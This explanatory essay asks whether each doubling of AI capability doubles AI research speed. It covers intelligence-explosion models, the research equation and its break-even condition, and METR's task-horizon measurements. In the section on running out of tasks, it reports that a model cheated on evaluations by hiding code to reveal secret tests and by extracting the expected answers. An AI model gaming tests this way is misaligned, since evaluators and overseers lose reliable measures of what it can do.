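# Does each doubling of AI capability double the speed of AI research?

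## The claim and what it would imply

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that make them, and researchers there give them a growing share of the other work, from running experiments to proposing ideas. If better systems speed up AI research, even better systems will arrive sooner and speed it up again. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

It is unclear whether the loop would give AI research a temporary boost, a lasting one, or an acceleration in which each speedup causes further speedups. People call the last case an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. The paper focuses on an explosion through software alone, meaning better algorithms, data and code. New chips take years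 of construction and manufacturing, whereas an improved AI system can start work on its successor almost at once.

Many arguments for an intelligence explosion assume that when AI becomes twice as capable, AI research goes twice as fast, so the gains compound. This combines an assumption about how much research gets done with one about how much progress that research produces, and the second can be false even if the first is true.

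### Good's argument and Solomonoff's clock

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than humans can. Those machines could in turn design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

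I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument includes no timescale. The machines in the sequence could arrive a week apart or a century apart, and the steps between them could grow or shrink.

Twenty years later Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, added the clock. His model mostly circulates in a simplified form, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while humans do the research. Now let AI systems of human ability take the research over, and let them run on the computers that they improve. After two years the computers are twice as fast, and so are the researchers. The two years of work that the next doubling needs now fit into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so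 on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum has infinitely many terms but never exceeds four years. The tenth doubling, which makes the machines about a thousand times as fast as at the start, ends roughly a day and a half before the four years are up, and all the later doublings happen in the time that remains.

This series does not appear in the 1985 essay. In Solomonoff's own model, the number of researchers grows because a fixed yearly budget buys artificial computer scientists, who join the human ones. Computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the whole community. It doubles every four years with the humans alone, and every two years once the machines match them in number. For any budget above zero, the community becomes infinite after a finite time. Solomonoff puts that time at 4.62 years if one year's budget, at starting prices, buys the equal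 of the entire human community, 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget, and 21.51 years with a hundredth.

He did not believe in the infinity, warning that results of this kind usually mark where the equations stop being valid. He settled for a community that grows at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. He also recognized that the model's weakest point was its assumption that computing costs would keep falling. They had done so only because radically new technologies kept appearing, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he could offer only faith based on past performance that more would be discovered.

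Both versions assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote out the two-year series in 1996, stated this assumption explicitly. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes him as writing that computing speed doubles every two "subjective years of work", meaning years as the sped-up researcher experiences them. (Yudkowsky later marked his article as obsolete.) History does not support the assumption. Ord points out that Moore's law, the long regular doubling of computing power, has needed increasing amounts of labour and capital to keep going.

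### Research effort and the rate of progress

"Research speed" can mean either research effort (the useful work done per year) or the rate of progress (the number of times the technology doubles per year). Suppose a laboratory has a hundred researchers and its technology doubles every year. If it brings in AI systems that do the work of another hundred people, its research effort doubles. But if each further improvement by then takes twice as much work to find, the technology still doubles once a year, so its rate of progress has not changed.

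People who report a speed-up from AI often mean effort. An explosion needs the rate of progress to rise, and keep rising.

There are good reasons to expect that doubling AI capability won't always double the speed of AI research. Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones early. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI developers have already made: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

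Most recent work puts effort and progress together in one equation, which descends from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = E^λ A^(1−β)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- A is the level of AI technology. Authors often take it to be algorithmic efficiency, that is, how little computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard, or to run one.
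- dA/dt is the amount by which A grows per unit of time.
- E is research effort, the work of humans and AI together, counted in researcher-equivalents.
- λ (lambda) is a number above zero and no greater than one, and it captures the waste in parallel work. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the output. At λ = 0.5 it takes four times the effort, because people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
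- β (beta) captures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0 a constant effort raises the technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 1 the same effort adds only a constant amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

A full statement of the equation has a constant in front that sets the units; it makes no difference to what follows.

Dividing both sides by A turns the left side into the rate of progress:

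(dA/dt)/A = E^λ A^(−β)

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long survey of the field's problems, separates two meanings of speed by relating research inputs to the proportional growth of the technology. The equation includes a drag term, A^(−β), which slows growth more as the technology improves. If research effort stays constant and β is above zero, the proportional growth rate falls. A constant research staff therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth, as Ord notes of Jones's model. This makes the exponential trends of recent years weaker evidence than they look that AI is speeding up its own research. Staffs and computing budgets have also been growing quickly, and growing inputs can produce exponential growth without any help from AI.

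### The break-even point

The loop closes if better technology supplies more research effort. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies E by 2^e, where e is an elasticity (the percentage change in effort for a one per cent change in technology), not the constant 2.718. At e = 1, effort doubles whenever technology doubles. At e = 0.5, it rises by a factor of about 1.41.

Effort is then proportional to A^e. Putting this into the last equation gives

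rate of progress ∝ A^(λe) × A^(−β) = A^(λe−β)

Each doubling of technology therefore multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(λe−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λe) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up only if λe is greater than β. Dividing by β, and writing r for λ/β, turns the condition into

e × r > 1

The quantity r is called "returns to research". When progress is steady, r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r = 2, technology doubles twice each time effort doubles. If r = 0.5, effort has to double twice for technology to double once.

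Each doubling of technology produces e doublings of effort, and each doubling of effort produces r doublings of technology, so one trip round the loop turns one doubling of technology into e × r doublings. The loop accelerates if e × r is greater than 1, and each round produces fewer doublings than the last if it is less than 1.

Here are five cases, all with λ = 1 and all with a first doubling that takes two years.

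| e | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no limit | half as long | just under 4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | equally long | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 times as long | about 150 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.93 times as long | about 15 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | twice as long | about 2,050 years |

With e = 1 and β = 0, the equation reproduces the simplified Solomonoff series. Effort doubles each time technology doubles, and ideas never get harder to find, so each doubling of effort doubles the speed of progress. With β = 1, there is no explosion. Effort still doubles with technology, but each doubling of technology takes twice as much work as the last, so technology keeps doubling every two years for as long as the equation holds. If β stays at 1 and effort responds only half as strongly (e = 0.5), progress slows, and successive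 doublings take 2, 2.8, 4 and 5.7 years.

The last two rows show that a doubling of effort for each doubling of technology is the break-even point only when r equals one. Progress can accelerate even if effort less than doubles when returns to research are high (r = 2), and it can nearly stop even if effort doubles every time when returns are low (r = 0.5). Anyone who argues for an explosion from e = 1 alone, or against one because e is below one, has left out half of the condition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* judged the evidence on whether r exceeds one to be inconclusive, and it remains in dispute.

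A feedback loop that falls short of break-even, and so never sustains itself, can still speed up progress greatly. If AI contributed nothing to research (e = 0) and β were one, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and ten doublings would take about 2,050 years with a constant human staff. With e = 0.5, they would take 150 years.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the three outcomes as fizzling out, exponential growth on a knife-edge, and self-sustaining acceleration. They dispute Good's "unquestionably" because a machine that designs better machines does not bring an explosion if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. They also note that e and r may not stay constant over time. An AI that is very good at improving one part of the training process can set off a spurt, which dies down once that part is no longer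 the bottleneck.

### Above break-even

If e × r stays above one, the equation, like the Solomonoff series, gives infinite technology at a finite date. Tadepalli's model has the same equation at its core, and its condition for sustained acceleration is the same as its condition for infinite technology.

Ord shows that this result comes from assuming a power law, in which dA/dt grows as A raised to some power. If dA/dt instead grows as A × log(A), the rate of progress rises without limit and A outgrows every exponential, but A stays finite at every date. He also argues that a singularity is much harder to reach once a model includes the time each pass through the feedback loop takes.

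Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes the infinity would really happen. The models are meant to describe only part of the curve, before some limit takes effect. Refuting the infinity would not rule out a thousandfold improvement in four years, which would be enough to matter.

### What e contains

So far e has been a single number, but it is useful to split it into parts because the popular claim is about AI *capability*, while A in the equation is *technology*.

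Cunningham and colleagues distinguish how strongly AI capability responds to algorithmic efficiency from how strongly research effort responds to capability. The number e is the product of these two responses, and the paper's condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies e by the returns to research. "Twice as capable, twice the research" is a claim about the second response. It could be true and e could still be small, if better algorithms raised capability only slightly.

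Much of the literature avoids this problem by starting from the point when AI can do all of AI research. Chan and colleagues, for instance, state the condition as r > 1, without e. This works because, after full automation, one can define A as the efficiency with which artificial researchers run, so the amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by A. If each artificial researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. Effort therefore doubles when A doubles, so e equals one by definition.

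Under full automation, the claim is true by definition rather than by measurement. Before then, humans still do part of the work, and extra AI labour cannot simply replace them. Tadepalli models this earlier stage by separating efficiency, which is how much research AI can supply per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all. In his model, the long-run value of e is the smaller of two quantities, the growth in AI labour that comes from efficiency and the easing of the human bottleneck that comes from capability. An explosion does not require full automation in this model, because progress can still accelerate if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks quickly enough, even though it never reaches zero.

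The letter r means different things in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent on A once the loop is closed, which is 1 + λ − β when e equals one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls that exponent γ (gamma) and uses r for λ/β, the returns to research. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 1.5 in Ord's sense and 2 in the sense of returns to research. Both cross one at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. But their values differ, so putting one paper's estimate of r into the other's formula will give the wrong speed.

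### Proportionality, speed and intelligence

The same premise appears in philosophy. Chalmers reconstructs Good's argument in steps, from human-level AI to AI above the human level, then to AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. The final step depends on what he calls the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

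He also lists the ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, it might not go together with skill at design, or returns might diminish. In his example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, which yields 2.5 per cent in the one after that. These increases compound to a limit of about 21 per cent above the starting level, however many generations follow. Returns diminish more severely here than in the research equation, where a positive β slows progress but never halts it, because the power law has no ceiling.

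The thesis, like Good's argument, concerns the size of each step and not its timing. To conclude that the steps would come quickly, Chalmers has to add a separate premise, that advanced AI will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. He credits the "speed explosion" to Solomonoff and treats it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion. If both happened together, and every two subjective years of work produced a machine twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four calendar years.

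*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) extends this analysis and largely agrees with it, but puts much more emphasis on the distinction between speed and intelligence. Hutter points out that if an agent and its whole environment speed up by the same factor, nothing changes between them. He also asks whether the faster of two programs that give identical answers is more intelligent. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to find, and no amount of extra speed would improve on it. Humans, he observes, differ from dogs in more than speed. But he concedes that a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and that more computing power does lead to better decisions when a program uses it well.

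E measures research effort in researcher-equivalents, so a thousand fast but mediocre researchers can stand in for a few excellent ones. Tadepalli points out that in the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students must together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and it is hard to disagree. When a new AI system runs twice as fast as the last one, E doubles in the model, but whether research output also doubles depends on how much of the work can be done by adding more researchers.

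Ord remarks that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with more and more workers of a fixed quality. Real developers could also make the workers smarter, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more than adding workers. If so, the objection also suggests that the efficiency model gives something like a lower bound.

### The choice of scale

One difficulty runs underneath all of this. Every statement about a "doubling" depends on the scale, and AI technology has no natural one.

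In the steady case from the table, e and β are both 1, and effort doubles whenever technology doubles. If technology is instead measured by the square of the old score, a doubling on the new scale is only a 1.41-fold increase on the old one. Effort therefore rises by a factor of 1.41, and e drops to 0.5. The claim of "a doubling for a doubling" is now false, even though the researchers and machines are the same. The forecast does not change, because β also halves, which raises r from one to two and keeps e × r at one. Tadepalli makes the general point that data can pin down elasticities such as e and β only up to a common scale, while ratios like those in the break-even condition don't have this problem.

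Switching to a logarithmic scale causes more trouble. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength that tracks the odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are correct. Chalmers had noticed the same problem with the proportionality thesis. For any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He responds by admitting only measures that fit intuitive judgements of intelligence reasonably well, which helps in philosophy but gives empirical researchers little guidance. To test whether research effort doubles when capability doubles, they first have to choose a unit of capability.

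## Task horizons as a measure of capability

One rough measure of an AI system's capability is the length of the jobs it can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would take. A job that takes a person a day is usually harder than one that takes a minute, and time is a unit everyone understands. In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested ranking systems this way. He calls a system a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each. For example, a one-month AGI beats most experts on most tasks when they have a month for each.

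Ngo did not give a way to test his definition. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credit him with the idea and turn it into a measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. They define a system's task horizon as the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do it. This measure is narrower than Ngo's ranking because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

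### From timed humans to a horizon

The method starts with tasks that both people and AI systems can attempt. The 2025 paper used 170 of them: 66 that take between one and 30 seconds, 97 that mostly take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to write code for graphics chips that makes a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Software scores every attempt.

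METR then paid professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks, and timed each attempt. The more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. The researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks because no measured times were available.

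Next, each AI system attempts each task about eight times. The model runs inside a "scaffold", a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 100%) to its success rates, plotted against the logarithm of human time. In slightly rearranged form, the curve is

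p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and k is how steeply p falls as t grows. When t equals h, t/h is one, so p is one half for any k. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, not by how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Grouping short tasks together does not make a longer one, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. The human times are for people new to the job. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, which is less than an experienced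 member of the team would get done.

### The series so far

The table below combines several sets of measurements. The GPT-2 value comes from the 2025 paper. The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, the revised test that METR (2026) released in January 2026. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Clark (2026) in *Import AI 455*, and the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from a news report relayed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

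| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

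Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which means it grew a little over threefold a year. They also noted that o3, then the newest model, was above the trend line, and suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

Time Horizon 1.1 strengthened that suspicion. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The doubling time stayed at about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over two years, the horizon grows 13-fold if it doubles every 196 days and about 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

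Some of this speed comes from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. On the new one, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall. Still, the trend sped up when the tasks changed, so it is weak evidence of the exact pace.

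METR made a smaller revision in March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in the regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January values in the table are slightly too high for the newest models. This error is small compared with the ordinary uncertainty in the estimates. In January, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve.

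The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

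If every task takes twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles, but the time from one doubling to the next stays the same. An error distorts the trend only if its relative size changes with task length. One possible cause, which ErnestScribbler raises but could not test, is that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured.

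### What a fourfold horizon buys

Between February and August 2025, the longest measured task horizon rose from one hour to about three and a half. If the horizon doubled twice, from one hour to four, how much more likely would the system be to finish a full day's work?

Ord has proposed a simple model for this. An AI agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human time. Its chance of success then halves over each further stretch of a fixed length, as the radioactivity of a sample does, and this half-life is the 50% horizon:

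p = 2^(−t/h)

With a one-hour horizon, an eight-hour task is eight half-lives long, so the agent succeeds with probability 2^(−8), or 0.4%. With a two-hour horizon, the task is four half-lives long and the agent succeeds 6% of the time. With a four-hour horizon, it is two half-lives long and the agent succeeds 25% of the time. Two doublings of the horizon therefore make success 64 times as likely. An agent that was useless for day-long tasks may now be good enough for someone who can easily recognize a successful attempt.

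Under the model, the 80% horizon should also be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, since 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. The measured gaps are wider. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's 50% and 80% horizons for GPT-5, and METR published a similar pair for Claude Opus 4.5. Both pairs are from the original suite.

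| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model | 80% horizon as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The measured gap for Claude Opus 4.5 is almost elevenfold, while a single failure rate would produce a gap of about threefold. Success falls too early on short tasks and then too slowly on long ones to fit a single rate.

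The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks had all been equally hard for GPT-5, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

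Such a mixture widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. For example, suppose that Ord's model holds for each task, but the agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its combined success rate falls to 80% at 21 minutes and to 50% at 1 hour 51 minutes, which is more than five times as long. On eight-hour tasks, this agent succeeds 35% of the time, while an agent with the same 50% horizon and a uniform failure rate would succeed 5% of the time.

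Agents that notice and fix their mistakes would also flatten the curve, because an early mistake would no longer ruin a long task. Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at this. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, released in 2024.

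The value of a doubling depends heavily on the shape of the curve. On METR's logistic curve, with a fivefold gap between the two horizons, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at an eight-hour task 14% of the time, and a system with a four-hour horizon succeeds 36% of the time. These two doublings multiply the success rate by about two and a half, compared with 64 under Ord's model. A longer horizon still helps, but much of the improvement is on tasks the system could sometimes do already.

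The choice of horizon can also affect how much capability appears to grow over a single model generation. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the original suite rose by a factor of 2.1 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.08. Whether capability doubled between August and November 2025 therefore depends on which horizon is used, although both pairs of values are noisy. The choice makes little difference over the long run, because the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate in the 2025 paper (every 207 and 204 days).

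### Running out of tasks

METR can measure a system's time horizon only if the task suite contains plenty of tasks that the system fails. By 2026 it had few such tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, counts 19 software tasks of more than eight hours in one set. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

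Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the method can measure. The 95% interval on its horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks reach 16 hours. When METR added the model to its tracker on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The model was still the newest entry in August, so the public series ends as horizons reach two working days.

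There are also few human timings for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Paying experts for days of work on a problem they may not solve is expensive, and the longer tasks that the method now needs cost even more.

Cheating is another difficulty. METR runs its tests on computers that the AI agent can explore, and an agent that finds the hidden answers can pass without solving the problem. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

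An evaluator can score a run in which the model cheated as a failure, score it as a success, or leave it out, and none of these is clearly right. Scoring it as a failure penalizes a model that might have solved the task honestly. Scoring it as a success rewards skill at breaking tests. Leaving it out discards tasks in a way that depends on the model's behaviour, so two models are no longer scored on the same tasks. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on this choice. A better detector of cheating could therefore change a model's measured capability even if the model stayed the same.

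METR has since turned to other tests. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 based its capability results on five separate tasks, including the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks than the old suite had, as well as more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

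### Passing the test and doing the job

Unlike most research, each of the original tasks comes with clear instructions and an automatic check, and requires no knowledge of a project's history.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. If that continues, task horizons will be shorter on messy tasks by some fixed number of doublings but will grow just as fast.

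METR also tested AI agents on some real changes it needed in its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the predictions based on their horizons only when task length was measured by the contractors' times. A ten-hour horizon, as METR measures it, might therefore correspond to between half an hour and two hours of work by a person who knows the project well.

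A second reason to discount the results is that they rely on automatic checks. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source software, and solutions count as correct if they pass the project's tests. In March 2026, Whitfill and colleagues examined whether maintainers of such projects would accept these solutions into the software. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief online summary, maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

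Maintainers reject some human work too, so the rejection of half the passing solutions is not entirely due to AI. But if they rejected half at every task length, an agent would have to pass the tests on every task to produce usable work half the time. No real system does that, so none would have a 50% horizon for usable work. Maintainers presumably reject a smaller share of solutions to short tasks, in which case the horizon exists but is shorter than the one METR reports.

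Developers have begun to publish figures from their own work, and these imply shorter task horizons than METR's estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Half a year earlier, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

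*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. The size of the gap is less surprising than he suggests. Dividing 16 hours by the factor of 5 to 18 that separated contractors from maintainers gives about 50 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes the OpenAI figure. The agreement is only rough, since the companies, models and tasks all differ. His claim that the gap is growing matters more, because it would mean that the horizon on tidy tasks is rising faster than the capability that research needs. A constant ratio between the two would leave the doubling times unchanged. The company data cover only a few months, too short a period to show whether the gap is growing.

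The discount may be especially large for work that depends on judgement that no automatic check can supply. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at rating philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next depends on the same kind of judgement.

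Measured horizons can also understate what AI agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, when their measured horizons were about half a day. The results were imperfect but better than the horizons suggested, though these jobs had unusually precise specifications. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so any single horizon figure applies only to a particular set of tasks.

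### What a doubling means

Even a perfect horizon would leave the problem of scale. Suppose that the horizon is a power of the level of AI technology:

h = A^p

The horizon then doubles whenever A rises by a factor of 2^(1/p). Under full automation, research effort rises by the same factor.

| p | Rise in research effort for each doubling of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 1 | 2 times |
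| 2 | 1.41 times |
| 4 | 1.19 times |

Effort keeps pace with technology in all four rows, but it doubles with the horizon only when p is 1.

Suppose technology doubles once a year and is the only thing that lengthens horizons, although in reality growing computing power lengthens them too. At the pace of 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubles 1.9 times a year, so p is about 1.9 and effort rises by 45% per doubling of the horizon. At the pace METR measured from 2024 onwards, the horizon doubles 4.1 times a year and effort rises by only 18% per doubling, but in both cases effort doubles over the year.

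If capability is measured by task horizon and the horizon doubles every 89 days, research effort would have to grow about 17-fold every year to double whenever capability does.

As with the squared score, changing the measure does not affect whether progress speeds up or slows down, as long as p stays fixed. If p rose as technology improved, horizons could double faster and faster while technology grew at a steady rate. In the extreme case, which some forecasters consider possible, the horizon would become infinite at a finite level of technology.

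Tadepalli uses the task horizon only to estimate the share of research tasks that AI can do, and that share must lie between 0% and 100%.

Other researchers use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Epoch fits an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's result. This resembles METR's curve, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on the time humans need, while the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well the models do on it. Epoch therefore doesn't need to pay experts to do the tasks, and it can extend the index by adding harder benchmarks. However, ECI scores aren't tied to human working time, and they share the bias of benchmarks towards work that a computer can mark.

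Doubling an ECI score has no meaning, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Only differences between scores are meaningful, as with temperatures in Celsius. If each doubling of the horizon adds about the same number of points, the ECI behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, and a steady gain in points per year corresponds to a steady doubling time. Forecasters rely on such a relation when they use the ECI to guess the horizons of models that METR has not measured. Naam also criticizes this practice.

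On such a scale, "twice as fast" refers to points per year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's benchmark-based index and found that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The 1.9 compares rates of progress, and no choice of unit would make it a measure of how much more capable the models became.

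In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a higher ECI leads to more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which raises the ECI further. He infers that the first link is stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in the index recently coincided with a large increase in labour. But whether the rise was moderate depends on how much improvement a point represents, which the index doesn't specify. We can avoid this difficulty by asking whether, with computing power and human staff held constant, the next ten points take less time than the last ten.

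## Whether horizons stay finite, and how forecasts turn them into speed

A task horizon that doubles every four months is still a finite number of hours on any given date, and some tasks take longer than that. Whether horizons must always stay finite depends on what "horizon" means, and forecasters use the word in two ways.

METR's horizon depends only on a system's own success rate, not on how often people succeed at the same tasks. If that rate falls towards zero as tasks get longer, it drops below 50% at some length, so the horizon stays finite however fast it grows. People have finite horizons on this measure too. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) puts the horizon of the people METR timed at about 90 minutes.

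The second reading compares AI with people. In a footnote to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines a system's horizon as the task length below which you should use the AI and above which you should hire a person. An AI that outperforms people at every task length has no such threshold, so its horizon is infinite.

The two readings can give very different horizons for the same system. Suppose people's success rates follow METR's curve, with a horizon of 90 minutes and a low steepness k of 0.5. An AI with a three-hour horizon and a k of 1 does better than people on tasks of up to six hours and worse on longer ones. A successor with the same three-hour horizon but a k of 0.6 does better than people on tasks of up to 96 hours. With a k of 0.5, it does better on tasks of every length, so its horizon is infinite on Kokotajlo's reading, while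 METR would still report three hours.

An infinite horizon in this sense means that the length of a task is no longer a reason to employ a person. Research effort stays finite because it still depends on how many copies of the AI can run, how fast they work and whether they can do the other parts of research.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that superhuman AI doesn't need an infinite horizon, only one longer than a human working life. Forty years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, which is about 12 doublings from the 16 hours that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview. At four months per doubling, ordinary exponential growth would reach that in about four years.

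### Why later doublings might come sooner

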